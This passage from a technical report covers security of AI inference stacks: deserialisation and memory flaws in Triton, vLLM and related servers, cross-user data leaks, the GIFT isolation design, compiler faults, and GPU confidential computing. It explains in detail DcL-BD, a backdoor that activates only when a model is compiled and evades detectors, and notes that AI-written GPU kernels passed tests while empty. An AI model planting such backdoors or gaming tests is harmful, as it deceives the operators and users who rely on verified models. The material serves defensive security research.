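For the third step, Wiz mentions several possible routes to running code but withholds the details. Entries from the Pwn2Own contest support the claim that an attacker could run code. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes what appears to be the same leak. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes a write past the end of a buffer in the server's internal messages. Combined with other flaws, this write could let an attacker run code as root without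 logging in.

The severity scores of the individual flaws give little idea of what the chain can do. The name leak scores 7.5 out of 10 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025). The other two flaws are an out-of-bounds write, scored 8.1 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), and an out-of-bounds read, scored only 5.9 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23334* (2025). Two other Triton flaws from the same month scored 9.8, although their finder reports only that an attacker could use them to crash the server, but considers running code a realistic further outcome. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes how a new employee found them. Automated tools had flagged the suspicious code, but only manual work showed that a request sent in many small pieces made it dangerous.

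Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August. That month, GCVE (2025) recorded no exploitation of the leak but noted that attackers could automate it. In September, NVIDIA disclosed another flaw that let an attacker find the Python backend's memory region and corrupt it. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* gives 25.08 as the fixed version, so operators who had updated in August had to update again. A year later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) warned of vulnerabilities in all versions before 26.05.

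Wiz does not estimate how many Triton servers are exposed to the internet. Triton is probably much harder to attack when a company keeps it on an internal network, behind a program that builds the requests itself. But an intruder already on that network could still use the vulnerability chain to reach the models and the users' data.

### Why loading an object can run code

Programs often send each other structured objects, such as a request with all its settings. The sender serialises the object, turning it into a string of bytes, and the receiver deserialises it, rebuilding the object from those bytes.

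Formats like JSON can only describe data, such as text, numbers and lists. Python's built-in format, pickle, contains instructions for rebuilding an object. These instructions can make the receiver call a named function with certain arguments. This lets pickle handle almost any Python object, including ones that need special preparation.

An attacker can write a message whose instructions name a function that runs commands on the receiver's computer. The receiver runs the command while loading the message, so any check on the finished object comes too late. Pickle is designed to work this way, so it is a mistake to use it for messages that an attacker could have written.

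### ShadowMQ: the same mistake in six projects

Many inference servers use the ZeroMQ library to pass messages between the processes that run a model. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. In 2024, the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for building applications on Meta's models, used this function on a network connection that did not check who was sending, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* quotes the library's maintainer, who said that the function was only for trusted sources and that Meta had made an unsafe choice.

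The company then searched other projects and found the same pattern in five of them. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* gives these responses, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) dates that report to November 2025.

| Software | CVE | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
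| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check of the sender in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format, in June 2025 |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

The fixes differ in strength. Switching to JSON or msgpack removes the danger, because a message can no longer name a function to call. NVIDIA kept pickle and added a message authentication code, a check value that the sender computes with a secret key. This blocks attackers who don't have the key, provided the server checks the value before it unpickles the message. An attacker who takes over one process that has the key could still send malicious messages to the others. vLLM's change protects new installations, but an operator who chose to keep the old engine presumably kept the flaw too.

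SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo says that Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. In these cases the flaw clearly spread through copied code. Oligo found the flaw first in Llama Stack but does not identify any file that another project copied from it, so the evidence does not support The Hacker News's claim that the whole pattern began there. Several teams may have independently picked the same convenient function.

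Copying also makes repairs harder. vLLM's fix did not correct the copies, and their maintainers might not have known that the notice about vLLM applied to their code. Vulnerability scanners may also miss the flaw in the two projects that have no CVE number for it.

Oligo, which sells a product that detects such attacks, found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet and says that some clearly belonged to inference servers in use. The total may include machines that aren't vulnerable, because Oligo recognised the connections by the bytes that ZeroMQ sends at the start, and many programs use ZeroMQ without pickle. In an inference server, these connections carry messages between the server's own parts, so users have no reason to reach them. Operators can close them to outsiders without affecting the service, which protects even the projects that have no fix.

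Meta rated the flaw in Llama Stack 6.3 for severity, while the security company Snyk rated it 9.3 under one version of the scoring system and 9.8 under another. The gap may come from different assumptions about who can reach the connection.

ShadowMQ is stronger evidence than any single flaw of how closely this software had been examined. The danger of pickle was well known, and the function had been in ZeroMQ's Python library for about eight years. Each project could have found the problem by searching its code for that function. Others have found similar mistakes in code that loads model files. In *CVE-2025-23298*, Girnus (2025) describes one in an NVIDIA library for recommendation systems that could give an attacker root access, and calls the reliance on pickle an endemic problem.

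### When the data itself is dangerous

A format that carries only numbers can also be unsafe if the program trusts a message's description of those numbers without checking it. vLLM had such a flaw in 2025. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and vLLM lets clients compute embeddings themselves and send them as a serialised tensor, which is an array of numbers. vLLM loaded the tensor in a restricted PyTorch mode that should reject pickle's dangerous instructions, but it didn't check that the tensor was valid.

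The problem arose with sparse tensors, which leave out the zeros and store only the other values and their positions. This can save a great deal of memory. PyTorch's *torch.sparse* gives the example of a table of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers, of which 100,000 are not zero. It takes 400 MB in full and about 2 MB in sparse form. The same page has a smaller example with two rows and three columns, counted from zero:

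| Row | Column | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |

To expand this into a full table, a program sets aside memory for 2 × 3 = 6 numbers. If it stores them row by row, it writes each value to:

place = row × 3 + column

The last value goes to place 1 × 3 + 2 = 5, the last of the six places (0 to 5). But if the sender claims that a value belongs in row 4, column 2, the formula gives place 14, which is outside the table, and the program overwrites whatever is there. A check would compare every row and column number with the size of the table, and the number of positions with the number of values.

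PyTorch has such a check, but stopped applying it by default when loading tensors in version 2.8.0, according to the vLLM project's notice in CIRCL's *ghsa-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025). A malicious embedding could then crash vLLM and might let an attacker run code. The flaw, CVE-2025-62164, affects vLLM versions from 0.10.2 up to the fix in 0.11.1. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* records no exploitation as of 24 November 2025.

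OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) gives a severity of 8.8, assuming the attacker has at least a basic account. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the flaw as reachable without logging in, which would raise the score to 9.8 under the same formula. In practice, how much an account requirement limits attackers depends on the operator, since almost anyone can sign up for a public service with free accounts.

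PyTorch's current documentation page *check_sparse_tensor_invariants* still lists the check as off by default, so any other program that accepts sparse tensors from strangers has to turn it on or do its own checking.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* describes a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loading mode that let a malicious model file corrupt memory. One cause was that PyTorch did not compare the number of elements a file declared with the amount of data it contained. A file that declares 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes each should contain 4,000 bytes. If it contains only 400, a program that relies on the declared count will continue past the end of the data. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. Shi and colleagues also list an exploit that, on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, got around vLLM's fix for an earlier loading flaw, so the restricted mode is not a complete defence.

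### Why hardware isolation does not help

The users of an inference server share one process, so page tables, MIG partitions and virtual machines do not separate them. An attacker who takes over that process can reach every user's data.

Shi and colleagues demonstrated this on vLLM. They used a known flaw, CVE-2025-24357, to run their own code in the server, and changed the function that looks up each request's KV cache blocks so that it always returned the blocks of the first request. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, then each sent a greeting containing their own name, and both got an answer that began "Hello, Alice!" The GPU had run its normal kernels, which read only addresses the process was allowed to use.

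A bug can have the same effect without an attacker. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a fault in a caching system let some users see the titles of other users' conversations.

An operator could run a separate server for each user, but every server would need its own copy of the weights. For the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, serving ten users would take 1.4 TB of GPU memory for weights instead of 140 GB, and the operator would lose the savings from batching. That may be worthwhile for a bank or a hospital, but it is not feasible for a chatbot with millions of users.

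### GIFT: recording who owns the data

In August 2026, Shi and colleagues proposed a way to keep sharing the server without trusting it. Their system, GIFT, puts a small program called the monitor in its own virtual machine and gives it sole control of the GPUs. The inference server still decides what to run and when, but it never sees readable text:

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts each one with a key that only the user and the monitor have.
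2. The inference server arranges the encrypted requests into batches and asks the monitor to run GPU kernels on them.
3. The monitor decrypts the tokens, copies them to the GPU and records which user owns each piece of GPU memory. It runs only GPU kernels that the operator registered in advance.
4. Before each GPU kernel starts, the monitor works out who will own the results. If the kernel would mix two users' data, the monitor refuses to run it.
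5. The monitor encrypts every result with its owner's key before handing it back.

In the attack on Alice and Bob, the GPU kernel would have combined Bob's request with Alice's KV cache blocks, which GIFT's rules forbid. If the server misreported who had sent a request, the monitor would use the wrong key and the decryption would fail.

Researchers have long used this kind of method, information flow tracking, on CPUs. An earlier version for GPUs added tracking code to the GPU kernels and made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. GIFT avoids most of that work because a user's data usually fills whole rows of an array. Take a GPU kernel that adds the same list of model parameters to every row of a batch and sets negative results to zero. With *B* rows of *H* numbers each, the two methods need this many tracking steps:

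tracking every number: 7 × *B* × *H*
tracking whole rows: 2 × *B* + 1

For 32 rows of 5,120 numbers, that is 1,146,880 steps compared with 65. The monitor does the 65 steps on the CPU while the GPU is still doing earlier work, so they rarely cause a delay.

Shi and colleagues tested GIFT with vLLM and with DistServe, another inference server, on models with up to 72 billion parameters. They also built GIFT-CC, a version that uses confidential computing to protect the data from the machine's operator. The table gives the largest loss of throughput in each set-up. The last column compares GIFT-CC with an ordinary server that already runs under confidential computing.

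| Set-up | Loss against an ordinary server | Loss against confidential computing alone |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT with vLLM | 4.1% | – |
| GIFT with DistServe | 2.3% | – |
| GIFT-CC with vLLM | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| GIFT-CC with DistServe | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| GIFT-CC with speculative decoding | 10.7% | 2.1% |

In speculative decoding, a quick method proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. The last row shows that most of the 10.7% comes from confidential computing, which encrypts the traffic between CPU and GPU. GIFT also used up to 1.24 extra CPU cores and 130 MB of memory. The researchers had only one H100 for GIFT-CC, so they did not test it on a model spread over several GPUs.

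### What GIFT leaves open

GIFT assumes that the server never needs to read or change what users write. Many commercial services do, for instance to filter harmful requests, search the web or add a company's documents to a prompt. Those steps would have to move into the monitor, which would make the trusted program larger, or onto the user's device, where users could tamper with the filters.

Someone also has to write a rule for each type of GPU kernel. The researchers wrote theirs partly by hand, then used an automated tool to check them against a translated version of the code. They have rules for 29 types, enough for model families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Where source code is unavailable, they suggest inferring a rule from tests, but concede that such a rule could miss a leak. This matters for NVIDIA's libraries, whose source is mostly closed. A service that often adopts new models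 and faster GPU kernels would have to keep writing rules.

GIFT's design does not cover side channels, attacks that make the service unavailable, or tampering with answers. Shi and colleagues assume users will notice badly wrong answers, but this is less convincing for subtle changes. They base their case for GIFT's security on its design and do not report having outsiders try to break it.

GIFT still has to trust NVIDIA's driver, which has 1.4 million lines of code, compared with 5,600 in the monitor. The paper defends this by saying that CUDA has had no public CVEs in the past decade. That is hard to reconcile with the 13 driver flaws NVIDIA had fixed in May, unless the paper counts only entries filed under the name CUDA. But an attacker who controls the inference server can reach the driver only through the monitor's 32 functions and the registered GPU kernels, so many of the driver's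 flaws would probably be out of reach.

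## Compilers and numerical libraries that change what a model computes

GIFT runs only GPU kernels that the operator has registered, but a registered kernel can still compute wrong results. Compilers and numerical libraries determine how the chip does a model's arithmetic, so a fault in them can change the model's answers even if no intruder reaches the machine. In 2025 Anthropic described an accidental fault of this kind, and researchers at Columbia University built an attack on the same layer.

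### From a model to accelerator code

A machine-learning compiler translates a model written in a framework such as PyTorch into code for a particular chip. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, describe two stages. The front end represents the model as a graph of operations and simplifies the graph. The back end then turns each operation into machine code suited to the hardware.

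Much of the speed comes from fusion, which joins several operations into one GPU kernel. Without it, each operation writes its result to device memory and the next one reads it back. In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) examined GPU kernels that fuse three operations of a language model and run up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's separate kernels.

Fusion can also change the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues give a small example, in which the compiler works out the constants in advance:

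before: ((0.1 × *x* + 0.3) − 0.1) ÷ √1.0
after: 0.1 × *x* + 0.2

The two formulas are mathematically equal. A computer rounds after every step, and the second formula has fewer steps, so the results can differ in the last digits.

Compilers and libraries also reorder sums so that thousands of threads can each add up a part and combine the parts later. They may replace a division with multiplication by a reciprocal, or an exponential with a short polynomial that approximates it. Tensor cores, the GPU's units for multiplying small matrices, add numbers in their own order and at their own precision.

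### Why the order of a sum matters

The 16-bit format described earlier has ten bits for the fraction. Between 2,048 and 4,096, that is only enough to represent even numbers. Take *a* = 2,048, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1:

(*a* + *b*) + *c*: 2,048 + 1 = 2,049, which rounds to 2,048; adding 1 again gives 2,048
*a* + (*b* + *c*): 1 + 1 = 2, and 2,048 + 2 = 2,050

The number 2,049 lies exactly halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the usual rounding rule picks 2,048 because its last bit is 0. The error can grow with repeated additions. Adding a thousand 1s to 2,048 one at a time still gives 2,048, while adding the 1s together first gives 3,048. Good numerical code avoids this by keeping the running total in 32 bits even when the inputs are 16-bit.

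With 32-bit numbers, the differences are usually tiny. Chen and colleagues compiled three image-recognition models with three compilers, for a CPU and a GPU, and compared the outputs on 100 inputs each time. The outputs never matched exactly. The largest differences ranged from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², but the model's chosen label never changed.

But a tiny difference can have a large effect when a program uses a number to make a decision, for example by picking the highest score or checking whether a value exceeds a threshold. Both 2025 cases involve this kind of decision.

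### An accident: Claude and the TPU compiler

Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some users got worse answers in August and early September of that year. One of the three causes was a fault in XLA:TPU, the compiler that produces code for TPUs.

The fault affected the choice of the next token. Claude picks at random from the most likely tokens, using just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. To find these tokens quickly, Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k, which may miss some unlikely tokens, though this should not matter.

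In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when it should always have picked it. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the TPU runs those faster. As a result, different steps ranked different tokens as the most likely.

For example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4012. In bf16, which has only seven bits for the fraction, this rounds to about 0.4004. If one step finds a maximum of 0.4012 and the next uses the rounded probabilities to keep only tokens that reach that maximum, the top token is removed.

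Anthropic added a workaround for the mismatch. In August 2025 it found the cause, rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, approximate top-k returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. Anthropic's account dates the change to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.

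Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The fault did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms.

Anthropic does not say how many requests the compiler fault affected. Its account gives percentages only for a separate error, which sent requests to the wrong type of server. That error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The third problem, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

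Several things kept Anthropic's tests from catching the compiler fault:

- Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so its scores on standard tests hardly changed.
- The fault came and went with unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.
- Approximate top-k gave correct results on a CPU, so a test run there would have passed.
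- The three problems overlapped and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to one cause.
- Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Anthropic switched to an exact version of top-k, which had a much smaller performance penalty than before, and moved some other operations to 32 bits. It also began working with the compiler's developers on a fix. A test that checked only whether the most likely token was among the candidates, as it always must be, might have found the fault sooner. A program can run that test on real traffic without judging the quality of an answer.

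Nothing in the account suggests that anyone caused the fault deliberately or exploited it. But the incident shows that a compiler fault can degrade a major AI service for more than a week without the company's tests identifying it.

### An attack: a backdoor that appears on compilation

A backdoor makes a model give an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. Chen and colleagues asked whether an attacker could publish a model in which the trigger does nothing until someone compiles the model. The victim downloads the model, tests it, finds nothing wrong and compiles it with an official, unmodified compiler. The attacker has no access to the victim's machine.

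The attack, DcL-BD, exploits the small numerical differences that compilation causes. Many activation functions in neural networks turn negative numbers into zero and let positive numbers through. Suppose that an input with the trigger produces 0.8000001 at one point in the original model and 0.8000003 in the compiled one. If the attacker subtracts a threshold between these two values, the original model passes on zero, while the compiled model passes on a small positive number that the rest of the network can react to.

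The researchers split the model in two at its first activation layer and prepared it in three steps:

1. They designed a trigger that pushes the first part's outputs above the values that ordinary inputs produce.
2. They compiled the first part and searched for thresholds that only the combination of trigger and compiled model would usually exceed.
3. They trained the second part to give the attacker's label when the signal is present and the correct label when it is not.

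They tested six image-recognition models with PyTorch's own compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime, each on a CPU and a GPU. They also ran smaller tests with other compilers and with two text classifiers. The table shows how often an input with the trigger received the attacker's label.

| Models and compilers | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Six image models, three main compilers | 0.6% to 10.8% | 96.6% to 100% |
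| One small image model, TensorRT and MLIR | About 10.7% | 100% |
| BERT and RoBERTa, on two text datasets each | 1% to 19% | 99% |

For the image models, the figures before compilation are close to chance. The paper's summary gives a success rate of 100%, but the detailed results are slightly lower for some combinations.

Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models. On inputs without the trigger, the original and compiled versions predicted the same label at least 99.9% of the time. The attack reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by up to 3 percentage points compared with a clean model, but a victim would need a clean version of the same model to notice the drop.

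An attacker can also target a single combination of compiler and hardware. In one test, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but no better than guessing with the other five combinations. A reviewer who tested the compiled model on a CPU would have missed the backdoor. Without this targeting, a backdoor prepared for one compiler sometimes worked with others, but how often varied widely.

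The attack works only if the victim compiles the model and the attacker either knows which compiler the victim uses or is lucky enough that the backdoor transfers to it. A compiler update that changed the rounding might disable the backdoor. The researchers tested models that choose from a fixed list of labels, not models that generate text, and they report no case of anyone using the attack outside the laboratory. Further training of the models reduced the success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, which was still above guessing.

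Chen and colleagues also examined 100 popular models from Hugging Face, the main public collection of AI models, and report "natural triggers" in 31 of them. They used an optimisation method to create images for which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether compiling the model changed which score was highest. Next, they replaced as much of each image as they could with random values while the change still occurred at least 80% of the time. In one example they could replace 25,373 pixels, so about half the image had to stay the same if it was the common size of 224 by 224 pixels. These models are sensitive to rounding on specially made images, but nobody planted a backdoor in them, and the method does not let an attacker choose any label for any image.

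### Comparing outputs, and what the tolerance hides

The simplest way to validate compilation is to run the same inputs through the model before and after, and compare the outputs. Since they rarely match exactly, someone has to decide how much difference to accept. A common rule, which Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describe as standard for AI-written GPU kernels, accepts a result if:

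difference ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × size of the correct value

If the correct value is 1, anything from 0.98 to 1.02 passes, and if it is 0.005, zero passes. This kind of test catches large errors on the inputs tested, but it cannot detect the far smaller differences that DcL-BD uses, and random inputs will almost never contain the trigger.

The rule matters more now that AI systems write GPU kernels faster than experts can review them. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write replacements for 100 standard operations and retry until each passed the tests in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark. Two of the accepted GPU kernels were empty. The paper does not explain how they passed, but the output memory may still have held the correct answer from the reference run.

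Shah and Shrestha tested 2,638 AI-written GPU kernels that had already passed another project's checks, and 39.5% failed at least one check that doesn't depend on an error tolerance. Most of the failures involve infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0 ÷ 0). The original operation passes these values on, so the user can see that something has gone wrong, but the replacement returns an ordinary number. When the check for these values is excluded, 8.7% of the kernels fail. The kernels came from a collection of training examples for AI models, so neither figure is an error rate for software in use.

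The comparison is stronger with a reference implementation, a slow, simple version of the operation that preferably runs at higher precision. When two results differ, the reference shows which is closer to correct. Anthropic's exact top-k could serve as a reference for the approximate one. But the comparison has to use the same chip, batch sizes and neighbouring operations as the real service, or it will miss faults that depend on them.

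Comparing results from repeated runs of the same GPU kernel needs no tolerance, because most GPU kernels should give exactly the same result every time. If the results differ, the likely cause is a race, in which threads access the same memory without a guaranteed order. RESOLVE runs a GPU kernel repeatedly, delays some of its memory accesses and compares every byte of the results. It caught 92 of 143 GPU kernels with deliberately added synchronisation errors. Of the 51 it missed, 28 had races that did not affect the result and 3 had errors in code that never ran. The other 20 had races between threads in the same group of 32, which the tool cannot separate.

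The same test found four previously unreported problems in three "mega-kernels", very large GPU kernels that combine much of a model's work. Two were clear bugs. In one, several groups of threads wrote to the same temporary storage. In the other two problems, timing affected which tokens were dropped from an overloaded part of the model, and it is debatable whether that counts as a bug. Three of the four appeared reliably only with the added delays, so running the program twice would probably not have been enough to find them.

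Comparing repeated runs does not detect a GPU kernel that gives the same wrong answer every time. A model with a compilation backdoor would pass this check because it behaves consistently.

### Proving that a GPU kernel is correct

A formal proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones someone tests. In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write proofs that a GPU kernel matches its PyTorch reference, and used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify every step. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so the agents' mistakes don't weaken the result.

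One of their examples is a matrix multiplication of about 300 lines that lacks one synchronisation instruction, so one thread may overwrite part of a matrix in the on-chip scratchpad while another is still reading it. The program can pass every test on a GPU where the reading happens to finish first. The proof fails and shows where the two threads conflict. LARK verified nine of ten GPU kernels from popular software for serving language models and found a race in the tenth.

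The guarantee has two gaps that matter for security. LARK treats numbers as exact, so it leaves rounding errors to ordinary tests. It also models the GPU as having unlimited memory, so a GPU kernel that writes outside the memory it was given can still receive a proof.

RESOLVE also proves equality for exact numbers, but for complicated GPU kernels it has an agent write a simpler version first. That version must produce the same bytes as the original in every test, so only testing shows that the two are equivalent. The whole process took a median of 143 minutes per GPU kernel, compared with about a minute and a half for the repeated runs alone.

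Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, worked with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which let them catch differences that exact arithmetic hides. In one case the AI-written code returned −0 where the reference returned +0, and in another it ignored a NaN that the reference passed on. They treated functions such as the exponential as unknown but identical in the kernel and the reference, an assumption that can fail if the reference runs on a CPU and the GPU kernel uses a different library.

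| Tool | Arithmetic | GPU kernels proved | What remains to be trusted or tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARK | Exact | 9 of 10 from serving software | Rounding, writes outside allocated memory, the model of the GPU |
| RESOLVE | Exact | 11 of 14 written by AI | Rounding, the match between original and simplified code |
| Browne and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | 32-bit floating point | 22 of 30 written by AI | The translation into Lean, functions such as the exponential |

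The 22 successes that Browne and colleagues report also had to pass a separate check for memory safety and races. Opus 5 produced a matching calculation in all 30 cases, but only 23 passed the safety check. With GPT-5.6 Terra, 11 cases passed both.

Hardware also changes faster than the tools that check GPU programs. In *AI as a Compiler* (2026), an AI system translated GPU programs into low-level code, and an equivalence checker called Volta checked the translations. Restricting the AI to code that Volta could check made the resulting code noticeably slower. Extending Volta to support more of the GPU's fast features increased the amount of its code that users must trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and a mistake in those lines could let a wrong proof through. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) covers some of what Volta excludes, such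 as programs whose execution path depends on their data, but so far it has proved only simple versions of common GPU kernels.

None of these proofs would reliably expose DcL-BD. The original and compiled models are the same function in exact arithmetic, so a proof of equality would succeed despite the backdoor. A proof that the outputs match to the last bit would fail, but it would also fail for almost every harmless optimisation. An operator needs a proof that rounding cannot change the final answer, covering the whole model and not just each GPU kernel. Chen and colleagues know of no tool that does this.

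Until one exists, testing the compiled model is probably the most useful step. Chen and colleagues ran their detectors on the models before compilation, when the backdoor was inactive. The compiled version is harder to scan because it usually lacks functions for calculating gradients, which show how each part of the input affects the result.

### Reproducible builds and signed libraries

A digital signature shows that a library is the file its publisher released, so checking it reveals whether someone replaced the file on a download site or on the operator's disk. Reproducible builds allow a further check, because anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Independent groups can then confirm that the published file comes from the published source, which would reveal tampering inside the publisher's own build system.

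Neither signatures nor reproducible builds would have prevented the two cases from 2025. The fault that affected Anthropic was in the genuine compiler, and Chen and colleagues used unmodified official compilers. A signature would have confirmed that these tools were authentic, and a reproducible build would have produced the same faulty or backdoored result each time.

Reproducible builds are also hard to apply to much accelerator software. Outsiders cannot rebuild closed-source libraries such as cuBLAS. Some compilers time several versions of the code on the build machine and keep the fastest, so two untampered builds of the same source can differ. Both methods check files, so they would miss code that the driver compiles at load time and attacks like GPUBreach, which altered cuBLAS in GPU memory.

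## Confidential computing on GPUs and attacks with physical access

Confidential computing is meant to show a customer what a rented machine is running and who can read its memory, neither of which a signed library shows. The hardware encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine, and attestation gives the customer a signed statement identifying the hardware and the software it started.

NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on GPUs with the H100. Its documentation omits many details, so outsiders have had to work them out by experiment. The most thorough account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), first released as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*.

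### How data reaches a protected GPU

The GPU depends on the CPU for half of the protection. On an H100, the process has five steps:

1. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and assigns a GPU to it. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware. A firewall then blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region of GPU memory.
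3. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU System Processor agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 session keys from it, 32 of them for the engines that copy data.
4. Software in the virtual machine requests an attestation report, which the GPU signs with a key derived from a secret in the chip. The software traces the certificates back to NVIDIA, checks that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and compares measurements of the firmware and settings with NVIDIA's reference values. If everything matches, the customer can put the GPU to work.
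5. The virtual machine encrypts data for the GPU and puts it in a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary host memory that both can reach. The GPU fetches the data by DMA, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results go back the same way.

*PipeLLM* (2024) explains that the encryption in the last step is separate from the CPU's encryption of the virtual machine's memory. The GPU does not have the CPU's key, so software has to encrypt everything again for the transfer.

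The CPU also signs a report about the virtual machine, and the customer needs both this report and the GPU's. Intel offers a service that checks the two together but collects the evidence for each separately. CENSUS, a security company, tested TDX with an H100 on Google's cloud and found that the core attestation steps worked as expected.

### What is encrypted, and what the customer has to trust

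| Where the data is | Protection on an H100 |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine's memory on the host | The CPU encrypts it |
| The staging buffer and the PCIe link | Session keys protect the contents, but some control information stays readable |
| The GPU's own memory | No encryption; the firewall keeps the host out |
| NVLink connections to other GPUs | No encryption |

The unencrypted GPU memory is hard to tap because its chips are in the same package as the processor. An attacker would have to open the package to reach the wires, and would probably destroy it. NVIDIA's threat model excludes that kind of attack.

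The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory, but they could not test this. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a Blackwell system. Their introduction describes data in GPU memory as encrypted, but their list of what the system encrypts omits GPU memory. A customer who needs memory encryption should ask NVIDIA to confirm it.

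The customer no longer has to trust the hypervisor or the host's operating system. They still have to trust the makers of the CPU and the GPU, NVIDIA's closed firmware and CUDA libraries, and all the software inside the virtual machine, including the driver. The operator can still switch the machine off.

Attestation identifies software but does not show that it is safe. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that a model with a backdoor passes attestation if someone planted the backdoor before the hardware measured the model.

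### The cost when the model stays on the GPU

Forough and colleagues say that confidential computing on GPUs reduces throughput by 4% to 8%. That figure comes from Chrapek and colleagues, who ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on one H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The loss fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as batches and inputs grew.

At 2 bytes per parameter, that model takes 14 GB, and the GPU had 94 GB, so the weights could stay in GPU memory throughout the test. The survey describes the benchmark as covering Intel TDX and the H100. The paper did test both, but on separate machines, and the one with the H100 had an AMD processor. Intel supported the research, which also compared GPUs with Intel's own CPUs.

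Other measurements agree with this range. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found a performance loss below 7% for most requests and attributed it mainly to transfers between CPU and GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on an H200, with the loss shrinking as batches and inputs grow.

Asad and Grunseid traced much of the remaining slowdown to the commands that start GPU kernels. The CPU has to send each command over an encrypted channel, which raised the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. Their test program imitated a language model by sending about 181 commands for each round of tokens. A round took 2.6 milliseconds without confidential computing and 6.4 with it.

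The program can avoid most of this delay with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU kernels that the CPU submits all at once. With a graph, a round took 2.5 milliseconds without confidential computing and 2.6 with it. The researchers suggest a simple rule:

extra time per round ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

For 181 commands, the rule gives about 2.2 milliseconds, well below the 3.7 measured without a graph, so the rule is better as a minimum than as a prediction.

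The serving software matters even more. SGLang normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. Confidential mode forced the GPU to wait for the copy, but a patched version of SGLang removed most of the wait. The table shows the losses on NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU.

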